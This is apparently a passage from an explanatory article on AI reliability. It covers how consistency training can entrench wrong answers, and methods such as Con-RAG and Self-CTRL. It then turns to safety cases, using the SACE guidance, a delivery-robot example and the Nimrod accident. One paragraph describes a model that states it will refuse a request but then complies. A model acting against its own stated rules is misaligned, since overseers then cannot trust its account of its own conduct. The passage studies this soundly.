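Training a model to give the same answer to two wordings of a question requires no labelled answers, but the model can succeed by always giving the same wrong answer. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the model is independently right with probability p under each wording. Its two answers then differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Training that gradually reduces this probability pushes p towards 1 if p starts at 0.8, but towards 0 if it starts at 0.3.

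In a hypothetical example, p is 0.8 for 70% of the questions and 0.3 for the rest, and training has its full effect.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 65% | 70% |
| Right on all five attempts | 23% | 70% |
| Right at least once in five attempts, on the harder questions | 83% | 0% |

Training makes the model far more consistent and slightly more accurate, but retrying no longer helps with the harder questions, because the model now fails consistently on particular inputs rather than intermittently. The same process could entrench unwanted behaviour, a risk mentioned in the paper's title.

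Rewarding correct answers as well can counter this. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes Con-RAG, a training method for models that look up documents before they answer. It rewards an answer for matching the known correct one and for agreeing with answers to paraphrases of the question. The paper reports that, for short questions, this outperformed ordinary training on example answers. The method needs labelled answers and more computation. With six paraphrases and four attempts at each, for instance, the model must produce 24 answers for every training question.

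*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work that trains a model on both the clean and the altered version of a request. Another approach uses a small separate model to rewrite each request in words that the main model handles better. This leaves the main model unchanged, but it adds a component that could change the request's meaning.

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tested OpenVLA, a robot-control model that turns pictures and written instructions into movements. A version trained with an added consistency term succeeded on 81.2% of tasks with the original instructions and 82.4% with paraphrases. The true difference could plausibly range from a 4.4-point loss to a 7.2-point gain. Rewording made no measurable difference to this version's average success rate, but it still failed nearly one task in five.

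Developers also have to decide whether to change a model's behaviour to match its stated rules or change the rules to match its behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model so that the rules it states predict its behaviour. If a model's stated rule is to refuse a certain request but it complies, training can either make it refuse or relax the rule. Either change increases the agreement score, but a company whose policy requires a refusal can accept only the first.

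### Joining the evidence in a safety case

Tests, proofs and monitors each support different claims, so developers need a way to combine them. One way is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), from the University of York, provides patterns for such arguments.

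Their top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. They split this into two claims, one about operation inside the defined operating context and one about operation outside it. Developers then break these down further and give evidence for each part. Part of the case for the delivery robot might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The list of dangerous situations is complete enough | Observations of the intended streets and reports from similar robots |
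| The robot stops for people in daylight | Tests on a realistic mix of encounters, with an upper bound on the failure rate |
| The monitor brakes in time | A proof of its code, plus fault-injection tests |
| The robot recognises nightfall and reaches a safe state | Tests at dusk, including on slopes and crossings |
| The evidence still applies in use | Regular checks of recorded encounters and a review of every update |

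The other claims depend on the first, which is easy to forget. SACE calls for a separate argument that the developers have identified the hazards properly. Doubts about the claims also add up. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the five, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five are true is only 77%.

SACE doesn't cover everything in the table. It deals with work before deployment, so monitoring in use needs its own plan. It concentrates on a single system and leaves out the additional risks of several working together. It also assumes an agreed definition of "sufficiently safe".

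The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, lists objectives that can help developers find gaps. They cover three levels: preventing faults in individual computations, tolerating faults in the way components fit together, and setting requirements for the whole system. One objective is that the system should tolerate inputs unlike those it was trained on. For the robot, such an input might be a person in a carnival costume. The club says the objectives still rest more on theory than on practice and are not yet "proven through use".

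The main criticism of safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias. The developer usually writes the argument and wants to reach its conclusion, so the developer may collect supporting evidence and overlook the rest. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. A fuel-related fire destroyed one in 2006 and killed 14 people. The official review in 2009 found that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors and that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

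Independent reviewers can reduce this bias if their task is to look for flaws in the argument. The developer can also state in advance which events would require a claim to be reassessed, such as a new software release or a single case where the system misses a pedestrian and the monitor fails to catch the error.
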